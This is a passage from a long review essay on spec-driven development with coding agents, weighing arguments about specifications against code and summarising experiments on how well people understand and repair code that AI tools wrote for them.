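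Even so, an engineer can't tell from the code whether anybody chose to refuse every request when the store fails. They may be afraid to change this behaviour in case there was a good reason for it, when in fact nobody had thought about it. An eleventh line in the spec would have answered the question, but its author would have had to foresee the failure. Engineers who have built or repaired a rate limiter are more likely to do that, so the quality of a spec partly depends on skills its author may have learned by coding. An easy precaution is to have the agent list every decision it made without guidance, though somebody then has to read the list.

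### What a document leaves out

Naur would object that no document can hold a program's theory. A passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in August describes the loss in more practical terms, as the loss of a project's "shared language", which includes what its concepts mean, who owns what and why the system is designed as it is. Some of this is in documents and code, but the rest is in code reviews, conversations and arguments. Before agents, an engineer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask the colleague questions, and this friction helped maintain the shared language. A spec might record the outcome of such a conversation, but reading it doesn't give engineers practice in having one.

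Defenders of documentation can reply that it doesn't have to record everything. Parnas and Clements promised only that new programmers would not "depend completely on the old staff for their information". Storey accepts Naur's account of theory and still recommends written records. In her view, no individual needs to understand a whole system, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change it safely.

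This reply works well for constraints and reasons, but less well for new demands. Suppose the shop adds a live price feed that keeps one connection open for hours, so counting requests no longer makes sense. The engineer can start from the load on the order database, which is in line 1. But to choose a new limit, the engineer also has to know how the feed uses that database, and a spec written before the feed existed couldn't include that.

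### When a specification turns into code

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, the programmer Gonzalez (2026) argues that a spec precise enough to produce working software reliably has to become code or something very close to it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI invites users to give Symphony's spec to an agent and have it build the program in any language. The spec lists database fields and includes pseudocode for starting the program. It also gives a formula for the wait before each retry after a failure, which starts at ten seconds and doubles each time up to five minutes. The spec is already one-sixth the size of OpenAI's implementation.

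Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the spec in Haskell, a less common programming language. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository. Gonzalez also points to YAML, a widely used data format. Its specification is extremely detailed and has its own test suite, but most implementations still don't fully follow the specification.

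One failed build in March 2026 is weak evidence about what agents can do from a spec. The argument about precision is sound, but it applies mainly to specs meant to replace code. A spec that preserves design knowledge can leave the retry formula to the code and record why nobody should have to wait more than five minutes. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* argues for a middle level of detail on practical grounds. A rough prompt seems to save work, but somebody then has to check the output and clarify the goal repeatedly, while a full formal specification takes a lot of work before anything is built.

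Better agents weaken Gonzalez's objection because they fill gaps more sensibly and so need less detail. But they also weaken the argument that specs preserve design knowledge. If a three-line spec produces a good rate limiter, an engineer has little reason to write the other seven lines, which would have recorded the rejected queue and the payment exception.

Gonzalez also doubts that people who write specs think harder than people who code. Writing a spec is supposed to be slow and uncomfortable, but companies that adopt specs to save time discourage that kind of work. Gonzalez thinks Symphony's spec reads as if an agent wrote it. If an agent expands a short prompt into a full spec, the agent makes most of the decisions, and the engineer no longer gets the benefit claimed for writing one. Storey warns that documentation produced this way gives a team "the appearance of understanding", which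 makes cognitive debt harder to notice. Project records are better evidence than these criticisms of how many engineers write their own specs.

### Keeping the specification up to date

Specs also go out of date, sometimes quickly. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, describes a tool she built to help developers record and explain their decisions. One evening she made more than 20 commits to the tool with an AI's help and recorded none of her decisions. The next day, an AI audit compared the commits with her records. Its top finding was a new decision that contradicted a record still marked as accepted, so a colleague who joined that day would have read the opposite of what the code did.

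The new decision gave each student team its own website and database. Storey later explained that this was a stopgap, chosen because it was quick and easy to deploy, and that she planned to move to a single shared database. Someone who had only the code might reasonably have guessed that she separated the databases to protect the teams' privacy, and might then have defended the arrangement for years. Storey found writing up the decision tedious, but the write-up helped her resume the work some weeks later. This is one developer's experience with her own tool, but if an expert on the problem can fall behind in one evening, a busy team probably will too.

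Brooker replies that engineers should change the spec first and have the agent derive the code from it, so that the two stay consistent "for most changes". Whether they do depends on how the team treats the spec after building the feature. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes teams that discard the spec, teams that keep and edit it, and teams that edit only the spec and never the code. Every approach it examines starts with a spec, but not all aim to keep it, and many are vague about maintaining it.

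Even on a careful team, the engineer on call may fix the rate limiter directly in the code during an emergency. If nobody updates the spec, an agent that later rebuilds the limiter from it may undo the fix. Farrag notes that gaps in a spec reappear unpredictably when an agent regenerates the code. If the spec doesn't cover failures of the limiter's store, for example, one version might accept every request during a failure and the next might refuse them all.

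Agents can also reduce the work of finding these discrepancies, as in Storey's audit. *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (Breunig, 2026) describes spec-driven development as a feedback loop between spec, tests and code, and presents a prototype tool for keeping them in sync. Short specs are easier to keep accurate, because reasons usually stay true longer than details. If the shop raises its limit to 500 requests a minute, line 2 becomes false, but the reasons for exempting payment confirmations and rejecting a queue still hold.

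### Problems that appear only during coding

Parnas and Clements conceded that designers learn many details only as they implement, and that some of these details invalidate the design. The programmer Kent Beck made a similar point on the Feedforward Member Podcast. He was excited about spec-driven development at first, but he is wary of trying to get everything right in advance because he expects people's understanding of a problem to change as they act on it.

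Brooker agrees that teams rarely know all their requirements at the start. He argues that they can write part of a spec, see what the agent builds, and then revise the spec, which may be faster than revising code by hand. This process answers the objection that specs commit a team to its first ideas. Engineers may learn less from each round than they would by revising the code themselves, depending on what the agent reports.

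For example, a payment company sends payment confirmations to the shop, and these carry no customer account. Someone who codes lines 3 and 4 soon discovers this and has to find another way to recognise the confirmations. The easy solution is to exempt every request to the confirmation address, but then an attacker can send that address unlimited requests. If the agent adds the exemption without asking, the engineer may never learn of the problem, as with the delayed reset emails, and the spec won't mention it either.

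### Code as compiler output

Some engineers think worrying about code is out of date. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* summarises their position as "source code is the new assembly language". Engineers used to write a processor's low-level instructions themselves. Now a compiler produces those instructions, few engineers read them, and hardly anyone thinks this leaves engineers ignorant of their own software. On this view, engineers will treat source code the same way, and employers will judge them on what the software does. Brooker also places specs at the end of a series of increasingly abstract levels, from switches to gates to instructions to lines of code.

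In *Agentic Coding is a Trap*, the web developer Faye (2026) admits that programmers were sceptical of the early language FORTRAN too, for similar reasons. But he objects that "a higher level of ambiguity is not a higher level of abstraction". A programming language defines what a program does, and a correct compiler has to preserve that behaviour, so engineers can ignore the compiler's output without missing a decision about their product. By contrast, two agents that follow the same ten-line specification can produce rate limiters that behave in opposite ways when the store fails. An engineer who ignores the code won't know which behaviour the agent chose, and customers may notice it first.

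Supporters of the comparison can answer that two human programmers would also produce different limiters, and that managers have always relied on code they didn't write or read. Storey reports that some practitioners argue this way. But a manager can usually ask the person who wrote the code to explain it, while the nearest equivalent for agent-written code is to ask an agent.

Such explanations are useful and weaken the case for writing everything down. According to Storey, some practitioners think it doesn't matter how a system reached its present state, because a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know for the next change. That is reasonable for facts in the code, but not for unrecorded reasons such as the duplicate orders that led to line 6. An engineer also has to suspect a problem before asking about it, and needs a working agent at that moment. *Agentic Coding Is a Trap* mentions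 whole teams whose work stopped when Claude Code was down.

### Faye's reversal: let the model plan and write the code yourself

Faye reverses the usual division of labour by having a language model generate the plan and then doing the implementation himself. He described this workflow in March 2026 in *My AI workflow seems to be the opposite of what the industry is encouraging*. He had repeatedly tried writing a spec and handing it to agents, which worked "sort of". He found it hard to think of every complication in advance, and often saw that he needed a different approach only once something had started to take shape. The model also filled any ambiguity with assumptions.

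He now asks the model for possible architectures, adapts one to his needs and builds from it. Before AI, he used other people's starter projects for inspiration in much the same way. He still delegates some features, but writes about half of each project by hand. He thinks working in code forces him to consider security, performance and maintenance more precisely than he can in ordinary language. When he left the coding to agents, he felt that he had "inherited" a codebase instead of helping to create it, and within days he felt his critical thinking starting to fade.

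Faye's feeling of having inherited the code plausibly reflects lost understanding of the codebase. The fading he describes is less convincing as skill atrophy, because a developer with many years of practice is unlikely to lose much skill in a few days, and he didn't test himself. He is also developing a course on debugging, so he has some stake in the value of hands-on skill. When mpt.solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) attributed to him the view that engineers should type everything, he replied that he only recommends regular periods without AI tools. The article's author accepted the correction, but still prefers to guard against atrophy with tests, automatic checks and logs of past mistakes.

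Other developers have reached similar conclusions. Boykis (2026) felt mentally foggy after sessions with an agent, and now writes the first implementation herself before asking the agent to review it. In *On Agentic Tools and Lock-in*, a reply to Faye, Swift (2026) suspects that the struggle of implementation is "somewhat necessary" and compares it to teaching children arithmetic when everyone has a calculator. He adds that nobody has a precise answer.

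The developer Lalit Maganti's experience counts against Faye's approach. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Maganti describes spending weeks on designs that an AI had led him into, which felt productive but "collapsed under scrutiny". He thinks AI does better at implementation because code has to compile and pass its tests, and designs have no equivalent check. If he is right, Faye delegates the part of the work where a model's mistakes are hardest to detect. Faye has some protection because he compares several architectures and then builds the one he chooses, so he should run into many of its flaws himself. An engineer who codes the model's first plan without question has much less protection.

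Faye's approach would probably have caught the gap in the rate limiter's spec. An engineer who writes the call to the store has to write something for when the call fails, or leave an error that a careful colleague might notice in review. But the same engineer could build a sound limiter from a model's plan and never learn of the duplicate orders, unless someone who remembered them had written line 6.

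## Experiments on how well people understand code an AI wrote for them

Faye felt that he had inherited the code his agents wrote. Researchers have recently begun to test whether people in his position understand their software less well, usually by having them build something with AI and then questioning them about it. Oertel and colleagues reviewed 95 code comprehension experiments from an earlier survey and found none that tested people on code they had written themselves. Before AI, there was little reason to doubt that the author of a working program understood it.

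### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers have to measure how well programmers understand code separately from whether the code works. Researchers and teachers used to treat a correct change as good evidence of understanding, because it was hard to make one otherwise, but programmers can now get one from an AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) describes a graduate student who pasted in the first answer from GitHub's Copilot and passed all 13 tests, then scored 5 out of 15 on questions about the code.

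Researchers have tests for each part of codebase understanding. To test explanation, they ask participants what a function is for or why they wrote it that way, or have them sketch how the components connect. To test prediction, they ask what removing a block of code would do. To test whether participants can change a system safely, they ask them to find planted bugs or add a feature without the AI. Some also test recall, which is easy to score but matters less, since an engineer can normally look at the code.

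None of these tests measures only how well people understand the code. People can find a planted bug because they remember what the line used to look like, and success at adding a feature also depends on general skill and the quality of the existing code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sensibly scores understanding of the process separately from understanding of the solution, since someone may be able to recount everything an agent did and still be unable to explain the program. The quiz on which Anthropic found 17% lower scores among people who had used AI tested knowledge of general concepts, so it is better evidence about skill than about understanding of a particular program.

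### An agent that edits the code and a chatbot that cannot

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of AI help. In the experiment, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. Half the students had an agent that edited their files, summarised its work and let them accept or reject the changes. The other half had a chatbot that ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, but could not see their code. It answered questions about syntax with general snippets of at most five lines, so these students had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves.

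The students did not know they would be tested afterwards. A language model wrote 12 questions about each student's own program, and the students answered them without seeing their code, except for any snippets in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group, correct | Chatbot group, correct | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and functions does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
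| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. It was above 0.80 for all the questions combined, which researchers conventionally call large.

The widest gap is in recognising one's own code. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the agent group hardly recognised its own programs. This gap is not very important in practice. The gap in explaining what code is for is more worrying, because an engineer who doesn't know a function's purpose may remove or duplicate it.

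There was no gap on questions about predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but that is unconvincing, because the chatbot group did worse on them than on any other type. They also suggest that agent users still understood how the website behaved, even if they didn't know the code. That would fit the view that people can delegate the code and keep the knowledge that matters. However, the students could see the relevant snippet, so they may have worked out the answer from what they already knew about web programming.

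The agent group also had more code to understand. Its JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group, mainly because agent users finished more of the game. Finishing more of the game does not seem to explain their lower scores, since completion was almost unrelated to comprehension once the researchers controlled for the tool students used and their scores on a background quiz. But among agent users, those with shorter files understood them better, so code length may explain part of the gap. Engineers who use agents at work have even more code to understand.

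### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this. Agent users did about 4 percentage points better, a difference well within the range of chance, although their weaker understanding should have hurt them here if it mattered.

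Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, agent users gained about 18 points because they started from a more complete game, and lost about 20 because they understood it less well. They gained about 6 more points for which no cause was identified. Holding the quality of the starting game constant removes the 18-point gain and leaves agent users about 14 points behind.

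The uncontrolled result shows how well each group could make the next change, and random assignment guards against differences in talent. By this measure, the agent did no detectable harm. The controlled result estimates how the groups would have compared if both had started with equally good code. It depends on the further assumption that nothing else made some students both understand their code better and extend it better. The background quiz partly addresses this problem, but carefulness or motivation could still affect both. Some of the agent users' disadvantage may also have come from using an unfamiliar tool, since they had only a five-minute warm-up with the chatbot, while the chatbot group had used it for the whole first task.

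An engineer who has a complete first version but understands it poorly may therefore be no worse off when making one small addition. The controlled result is a reason to worry about later additions, because unfamiliar code accumulates if the engineer keeps delegating, while the benefit of a good start doesn't grow. The experiment didn't test this, since nobody made a second addition.

### How the agent users prompted and reviewed

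Most prompts to the agent copied or closely followed the list of requirements. Students who used such prompts averaged 0.654 on the comprehension test, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who translated requirements into code terms averaged 0.743. One student in the second group named the message to display, the type of page element to hold it and the heading to put it under. That student had done a little planning before the agent started, so the difference in scores is consistent with the idea that planning helps understanding.

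It is weak support, however. Of the 27 agent users, 25 copied requirements at some point and nine used code terms, so at least seven did both and count towards both averages. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average, 0.635. This is more likely because students ask for explanations when they are lost than because the explanations harmed them.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully also scored higher. The six who at least once accepted changes automatically, by typing another prompt without reviewing them, averaged 0.615, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777. The careful reviewers had also done better on the background quiz (71% against 60%), so part of the difference may be prior knowledge, although a regression that adjusted for this also estimated higher scores for careful reviewers. Even they scored below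 the chatbot group's average of about 0.84. Reading an agent's code before accepting it may preserve more understanding than ignoring it, but in this experiment it did not make up for having written less of the program.

Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across the experiment these ratings matched the test scores fairly well. The students still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

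### Searching for planted bugs

Oertel and colleagues compared people with themselves, which removes most differences in ability between groups. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. The three small Java tasks each required a single method: removing the final line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each person coded one task by hand, coded another with a chat model's help, and only read the description of the third. The researchers returned each program for correction until it passed a set of tests.

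An experimenter then planted four bugs, such as a reversed condition or a number that was one too high, in each of the participant's two programs. For the third task, the participant received a ready-made program with five bugs.

| | Code written by hand | Code from prompts | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per bug found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
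| Marked lines that had no bug | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participant's experience. The raw averages were longer (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds) but had the same ranking. One sentence in the paper swaps the self-written and unseen conditions, but its tables show that unseen code was the slowest, at about 2.7 times the estimate for self-written code.

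Faye's word "inherited" looks too strong for these participants. Their understanding of the prompted code was much closer to an author's than to a stranger's, so writing prompts and fitting the answers together must have taught them something. They still understood it less well than code they had written themselves. They needed about 22% less time per bug in their hand-written programs (plausible range 1% to 38%), which is fair evidence that a gap exists but poor evidence of its size. On programs this small, the gap amounted to seconds, while using the model had saved about ten minutes of programming.

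Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the bugs they caught in hand-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in prompted code. This advantage might not last, because engineers also forget code they wrote by hand.

Participants were slower to find bugs in prompted code if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts, or if more of the final program came from the model. Those who did both were especially slow. This was an unplanned analysis of a small group, but it agrees with the results for copied requirements in the web game. Here the researchers also measured how much people copied instead of sorting them into overlapping groups.

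### Understanding the description and understanding the solution

Before they knew they would be searching for bugs, 33 of the participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each task description and each program they had produced. Each additional point for understanding the program was associated with about 20% less time per bug. Ratings for the task description had no detectable relation to bug-finding.

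A task description is a short specification, because it states what the method must do and gives an example. The result therefore suggests that knowing exactly what software should do doesn't always help someone find where it goes wrong. If so, an engineer who writes the spec and leaves the code to an agent may be overconfident about being able to repair that code during an outage.

This result is hard to rely on, mainly because the description was on the screen during the bug search, so participants who had understood it poorly could reread it. Participants also only read the description, whereas supporters of specifications think engineers learn by writing one. And every participant had understood the two descriptions well enough to produce a program that passed the tests, so none of them was badly confused about the goal.

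The statistics are weak too. People rated their own understanding 4 or 5 in 54 of the 66 ratings for descriptions and 60 of the 66 for programs, which leaves little variation in the scores. One more point for the description could plausibly go with anything from 15% less time per bug to 22% more, and one more point for the program with 1% to 35% less. Those ranges overlap, so the data don't show that one kind of understanding matters more than the other.

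The type of bug also favoured people who knew the code, because an engineer can often spot a reversed condition from the code alone. If an agent had instead built the shop's rate limiter without the exemption for payment confirmations, the code would look correct, and only someone who knew the specification would notice the omission.

### Explaining why the code is as it is

Professional developers made up a small part of these samples. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, included 14 of them among its 69 participants, along with students and researchers. Each participant built a program and changed existing code, with up to 75 minutes for each task. They could use any AI tools they liked for one task and none for the other. After each task, a language model wrote technical questions about the participant's code. The median score was 100% after working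 without AI and 87.5% after working with it.

*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's summary of the experiment, reports that AI cut the odds of a correct answer by 42%. The loss was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something a certain way, but not for questions about where the code did something. This matters for the argument about planning because being able to justify a program is part of having its theory in Naur's sense, and participants who accepted an AI's design may have had no reason to give for it.

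Understanding fell most on the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests for a program that had none. Median completion was 42.5% without AI and 100% with it, while the median share of comprehension questions answered correctly was 100% without AI and 67% with it. These figures are rough because only about a dozen master's students did the task, some with AI and some without.

As in the web game experiment, participants had more code to explain when they used AI. The median participant completed 84% of a task with AI and 35% without, and it is easier to answer every question about a less complete program. Among the professionals and researchers alone, the difference in understanding went in the same direction but was not statistically significant, and there were only 22 of them. The experiment therefore does not firmly establish that professionals lose as much understanding as students,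 but it gives no good reason to think they lose none.

### Changing a system that already exists

Most professional work is on software someone else started, and experiments on existing codebases have found smaller differences or none. Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add two similar features to a sports application of 3,818 lines, the first without Copilot and the second with it. Copilot halved the time for the first part of the feature and raised the average number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. The comprehension questions covered the existing application and where to change it. Students answered 52% correctly without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

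All the students worked without Copilot first. By the second feature, they had spent up to half an hour in the application and could expect another test, both of which should have raised their scores. Their scores did not improve, so Copilot may have somewhat reduced their understanding, though tiredness could also have lowered the second set of scores.

Qiao and colleagues divided the students into two halves by their scores with Copilot. The higher-scoring half went back to look at the code about 11 times after writing or inserting some, compared with about twice for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring half. Reading an AI's answers seems to contribute less to understanding than checking how its code fits the system. But the researchers acknowledge that students who already understood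 more may also have checked more.

A study with a larger codebase had a similar overall result. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, including Storey, had 21 students add user registration to a web shop of nearly 250 files. About half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then sketched the architecture, answered multiple-choice questions, and tried to add a login feature without AI or the web. The average comprehension score was 0.62 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.59 in the group with it. Two students in the first group and one in the second completed the login feature.

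This is compatible with the results on newly written code. The published averages and spreads imply a plausible range from about 25 points worse with AI to about 20 points better, which includes the gap of roughly 17 points that Balepur and colleagues found. The questions also differed between the studies. People who delegate a new feature may understand that feature less well but still learn the surrounding system, because they have to navigate it. The students using ChatGPT also had to work out where each piece of code belonged, which a coding agent would have done for them.

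### People who kept the planning

Alakmeh and colleagues then sorted the same 21 students by how much they depended on AI to understand the system, plan the change and carry it out.

| Group | Students | Average comprehension | Completed registration | Completed login unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did all three themselves | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Understood and planned, but needed AI to carry out the plan | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 0 |
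| Needed AI to understand or plan | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |

Students who did their own planning and used AI for the code understood the system as well as those who did both themselves, and twice as well as those who left the planning to AI. Taken at face value, this is the strongest support in these experiments for engineers doing their own planning.

However, the groups can't be compared fairly. The researchers sorted the students after seeing their results, and a good architecture sketch helped place students in a more independent group while also counting towards their comprehension score. Three of the eight students in the most dependent group had no access to AI during the experiment, so it can't have lowered their scores there. They were put in that group because they struggled without it. The researchers also report that prior expertise strongly affected how much people relied on AI. The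 most likely explanation is that students who already knew web development could plan and also understand the code.

The table does separate understanding from skill. All ten students in the middle group could explain the system reasonably well, but none could finish the login feature alone. An engineer in that position might be able to judge an agent's plan for the codebase but not to take over if the agent failed.

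Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, looked more directly at planning. They gave a similar registration task to ten advanced students with some industry experience, five of whom had ChatGPT, and recorded everything they did. Three of those five succeeded, as did one of the five without it. ChatGPT made no significant difference to the share of time people spent understanding the problem or devising a plan. Access to AI evidently doesn't force people to stop planning, but with five people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large change.

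### What the experiments held fixed

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the requirements. The students building the web game had a checklist, and those adding user registration had a document that pointed them to the relevant files. Participants didn't have to decide what the software was for or when it was finished, which is much of what a specification records. They could still choose the approach and the data structures, but they did so while coding. In the web game experiment, chatbot users had to do most of the design and coding themselves, while agent users could hand over both, so the gap between the groups could come from the planning, the coding or the debugging. A student who designed the game carefully and then had an agent write it, as supporters of specifications recommend, would belong to neither group.

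The tasks were also too small to need much of a plan. A programmer can keep the design of one Java method in their head, and even the web game had little more than a hundred lines of JavaScript. In a larger system, engineers have to plan around parts they can't see all at once, so they could gain more from planning and lose more by delegating it.

The researchers tested people minutes to a few hours after they finished, so the gap could be wider or narrower by the time someone needs to change the code.

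Most participants were students who would never have to maintain what they built. Balepur et al. and Oertel et al. also hid the coming test from participants, because people study harder when they expect questions, as participants did in the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl et al. Ten participants in the Oertel study admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called this a problem for their future self. Professionals who expect to maintain their code may check it more carefully.

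The models in these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026. The chat model in the bug experiment, a version of Qwen3-32B, failed the grading task on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants had to find and fix its mistakes. Doing so may have taught them some of what they knew about the code. Engineers whose agent gets the code right the first time have less reason to look at it, and may understand it less. But better models might also write code that is easier to follow because it is shorter and closer to what people expect. These older results can't show which effect is stronger, and using a newer model would not by itself separate the effects of planning from those of coding. Balepur and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether plan mode reduces the loss of understanding.

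## Experiments on people who review a plan instead of writing one

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either write or approve the plan for a software change and then measured how well they understood the result. Oertel and colleagues varied whether people had a language model, and Balepur and colleagues varied what kind of AI help they had, but neither varied who did the planning. The closest evidence comes from people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, students who had to predict or explain code before using it, and essay writers who had AI help at different stages. Much of this evidence is about prose, and some of it measures how people feel about their work instead of what they know about it.

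### Reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge an AI's plan better when the software makes them stop and think about it. Designers call this interruption a cognitive forcing function. Hospitals and airlines have long used checklists for the same purpose.

Each of the 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw the AI's plan, usually six steps long, and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI.

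| Group | People | What the software asked between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Nothing, so they only clicked a button to proceed |
| Assumptions | 45 | What the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan |
| What-if | 50 | Which step mattered most, and what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | The assumptions questions, then the what-if questions |

Ghosh and colleagues defined overreliance as accepting work that contained a planted error. The assumptions group did this least and the what-if group did it most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The result suggests that some questions work better than others, but it doesn't establish that asking questions is better than asking none. Ghosh and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they conclude that the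 assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

The results conflict on accuracy, meaning how often people correctly judged whether the work contained an error. In the main results, the assumptions group was the most accurate. In the appendix, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks puts the same group last, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The model also estimates that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw results show that they did worse. Both contradictions would disappear if right and wrong answers had been swapped in the model, in which case the assumptions group would score 67% and the control group 48%. But the appendix also gives two conflicting tests of the difference between those groups, one significant (p = 0.002) and one not (p = 0.33), so the benefit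 remains uncertain until someone rechecks the data.

In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud while they did some of the same tasks. Four read the plan first, five focused on the draft, and three mainly used the plan for reference. The sample is tiny, but it shows how easily people neglect a plan when they can see the finished work. In plan mode there is no draft to skip to, but an engineer can still approve the plan unread and judge the feature once it runs.

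The questions made people look at steps they had ignored and return to the source documents. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. A question about assumptions led this person to notice that the plan relied on information missing from the source document. However, participants' ratings of the questions were a poor guide to the questions' value. Those who answered both sets gave the highest ratings for helpfulness but did not rely on the AI significantly less than the other groups.

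An assumptions question about the password reset might be what the agent took for granted when it chose a one-hour limit. One answer is that emails arrive promptly, and an engineer who thought of that might check the email module before approving the plan. For the rate limiter, a what-if question would be more useful, such as what happens if the store that holds the counts stops responding. What-if questions did worst in the experiment, but Ghosh and colleagues suggest that they may be more useful in technical work when people check for unusual cases and failures, so the experiment's ranking of question types may not hold for software.

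The experiment can't show what people lose by reviewing a plan instead of writing one, because all participants were reviewers. Finding an error in a plan takes some understanding of it, but the researchers did not test whether participants could explain the plan or remember it later.

### Predicting or explaining code before using it

Some experiments with programming students come closer to planning, because the students have to work out what a program should do before they see the code. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of making students engage with an AI's code. A baseline group received only the code and an explanation.

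The technique most like planning was Lead-and-Reveal. The AI writes a program but hides it from the student. It then asks what needs to happen at each step and reveals the matching line after the student answers. In Trace-and-Predict, students see the whole program and predict the values it will hold as it runs. In the first experiment, 82 students from a data structures course each used one technique to practise on four tasks, then wrote two similar programs without AI. In the second, 42 students used the baseline and revised versions of both techniques, each on a different topic, then filled in missing lines of code without AI.

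| Average score without AI | Received the code | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Second experiment | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |

Lead-and-Reveal's large advantage in the first experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), and each technique had only ten or eleven students. The advantage disappeared in the second experiment. The baseline had improved, since students could now hover over any line to see an explanation, and filling in missing lines may be a less sensitive test than writing a program. Even so, the two experiments give little reason to expect a large gain in skill. Lead-and-Reveal also took students about 50% longer than the baseline in the first experiment and about 80% longer in the second.

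The technique did help students judge their own ability. Their confidence that they could write similar code alone matched their later performance more closely than when they were simply given the code. This could be useful at work even without a gain in skill, because engineers who know they don't understand a change can study it before an outage.

In Lead-and-Reveal, the AI has already chosen the solution and the student has to guess it, which is quite different from writing a plan. One student felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing", and another had expected to solve the problem differently. Someone who writes their own plan can follow their own idea and find out whether it works. The weak results for Lead-and-Reveal are therefore little evidence against planning by hand.

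Another of the seven techniques resembles Faye's way of working. The AI wrote an outline in pseudocode and the student turned it into a program, with hints available. Several students thought this encouraged them to solve the problem themselves, but one felt they were "just following instructions". Kazemitabaar and colleagues did not count it among the most effective techniques. Faye also chooses the architecture, so he has more to decide than these students did.

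Explaining code after seeing it had a larger effect in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026). Two groups of novices built the same program with the same language model, but one group had to explain the AI's code before using it. Both groups' programs worked equally well at first. When the novices later had to repair them, the failure rate was 38 percentage points lower in the group that had explained the code, or about half the other group's rate. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the other group failed.

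These results are compatible with those of Kazemitabaar and colleagues, because the tests measured different things. Repairing a program that someone has already explained depends heavily on understanding that program, whereas writing a new program depends on general skill. Explaining code may therefore preserve people's understanding of a codebase without improving their general skill much. Researchers would have to give the same people both tests to check this.

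These novices kept much more of their understanding even though they hadn't written the code, which is encouraging for plan approval. An engineer who had to explain an agent's plan before approving it might benefit in the same way. However, a plan contains less detail than code, and the engineer might explain it well but miss what it leaves out.

Requiring an explanation for every change would also annoy experienced engineers, who already understand many of the changes they delegate. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, propose a less disruptive system called SHIELD. It runs alongside a coding agent, looks for decisions the developer may not understand, and queues questions about them for the developer to answer later. If the answers reveal a gap, it offers a short lesson. Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype but have not yet tested its effect on learning. Developers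 can also leave the questions unanswered, including busy developers, who may need them most.

### AI help at different stages of an essay

In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) varied the stage at which people had AI help. They had 253 people write short essays with no AI, with AI help in planning, with an AI draft based on their own outline, or with AI help in revising. Participants then rated how much the essay felt like their own. All three kinds of help reduced this feeling of ownership, with planning help reducing it only slightly and the AI draft reducing it most.

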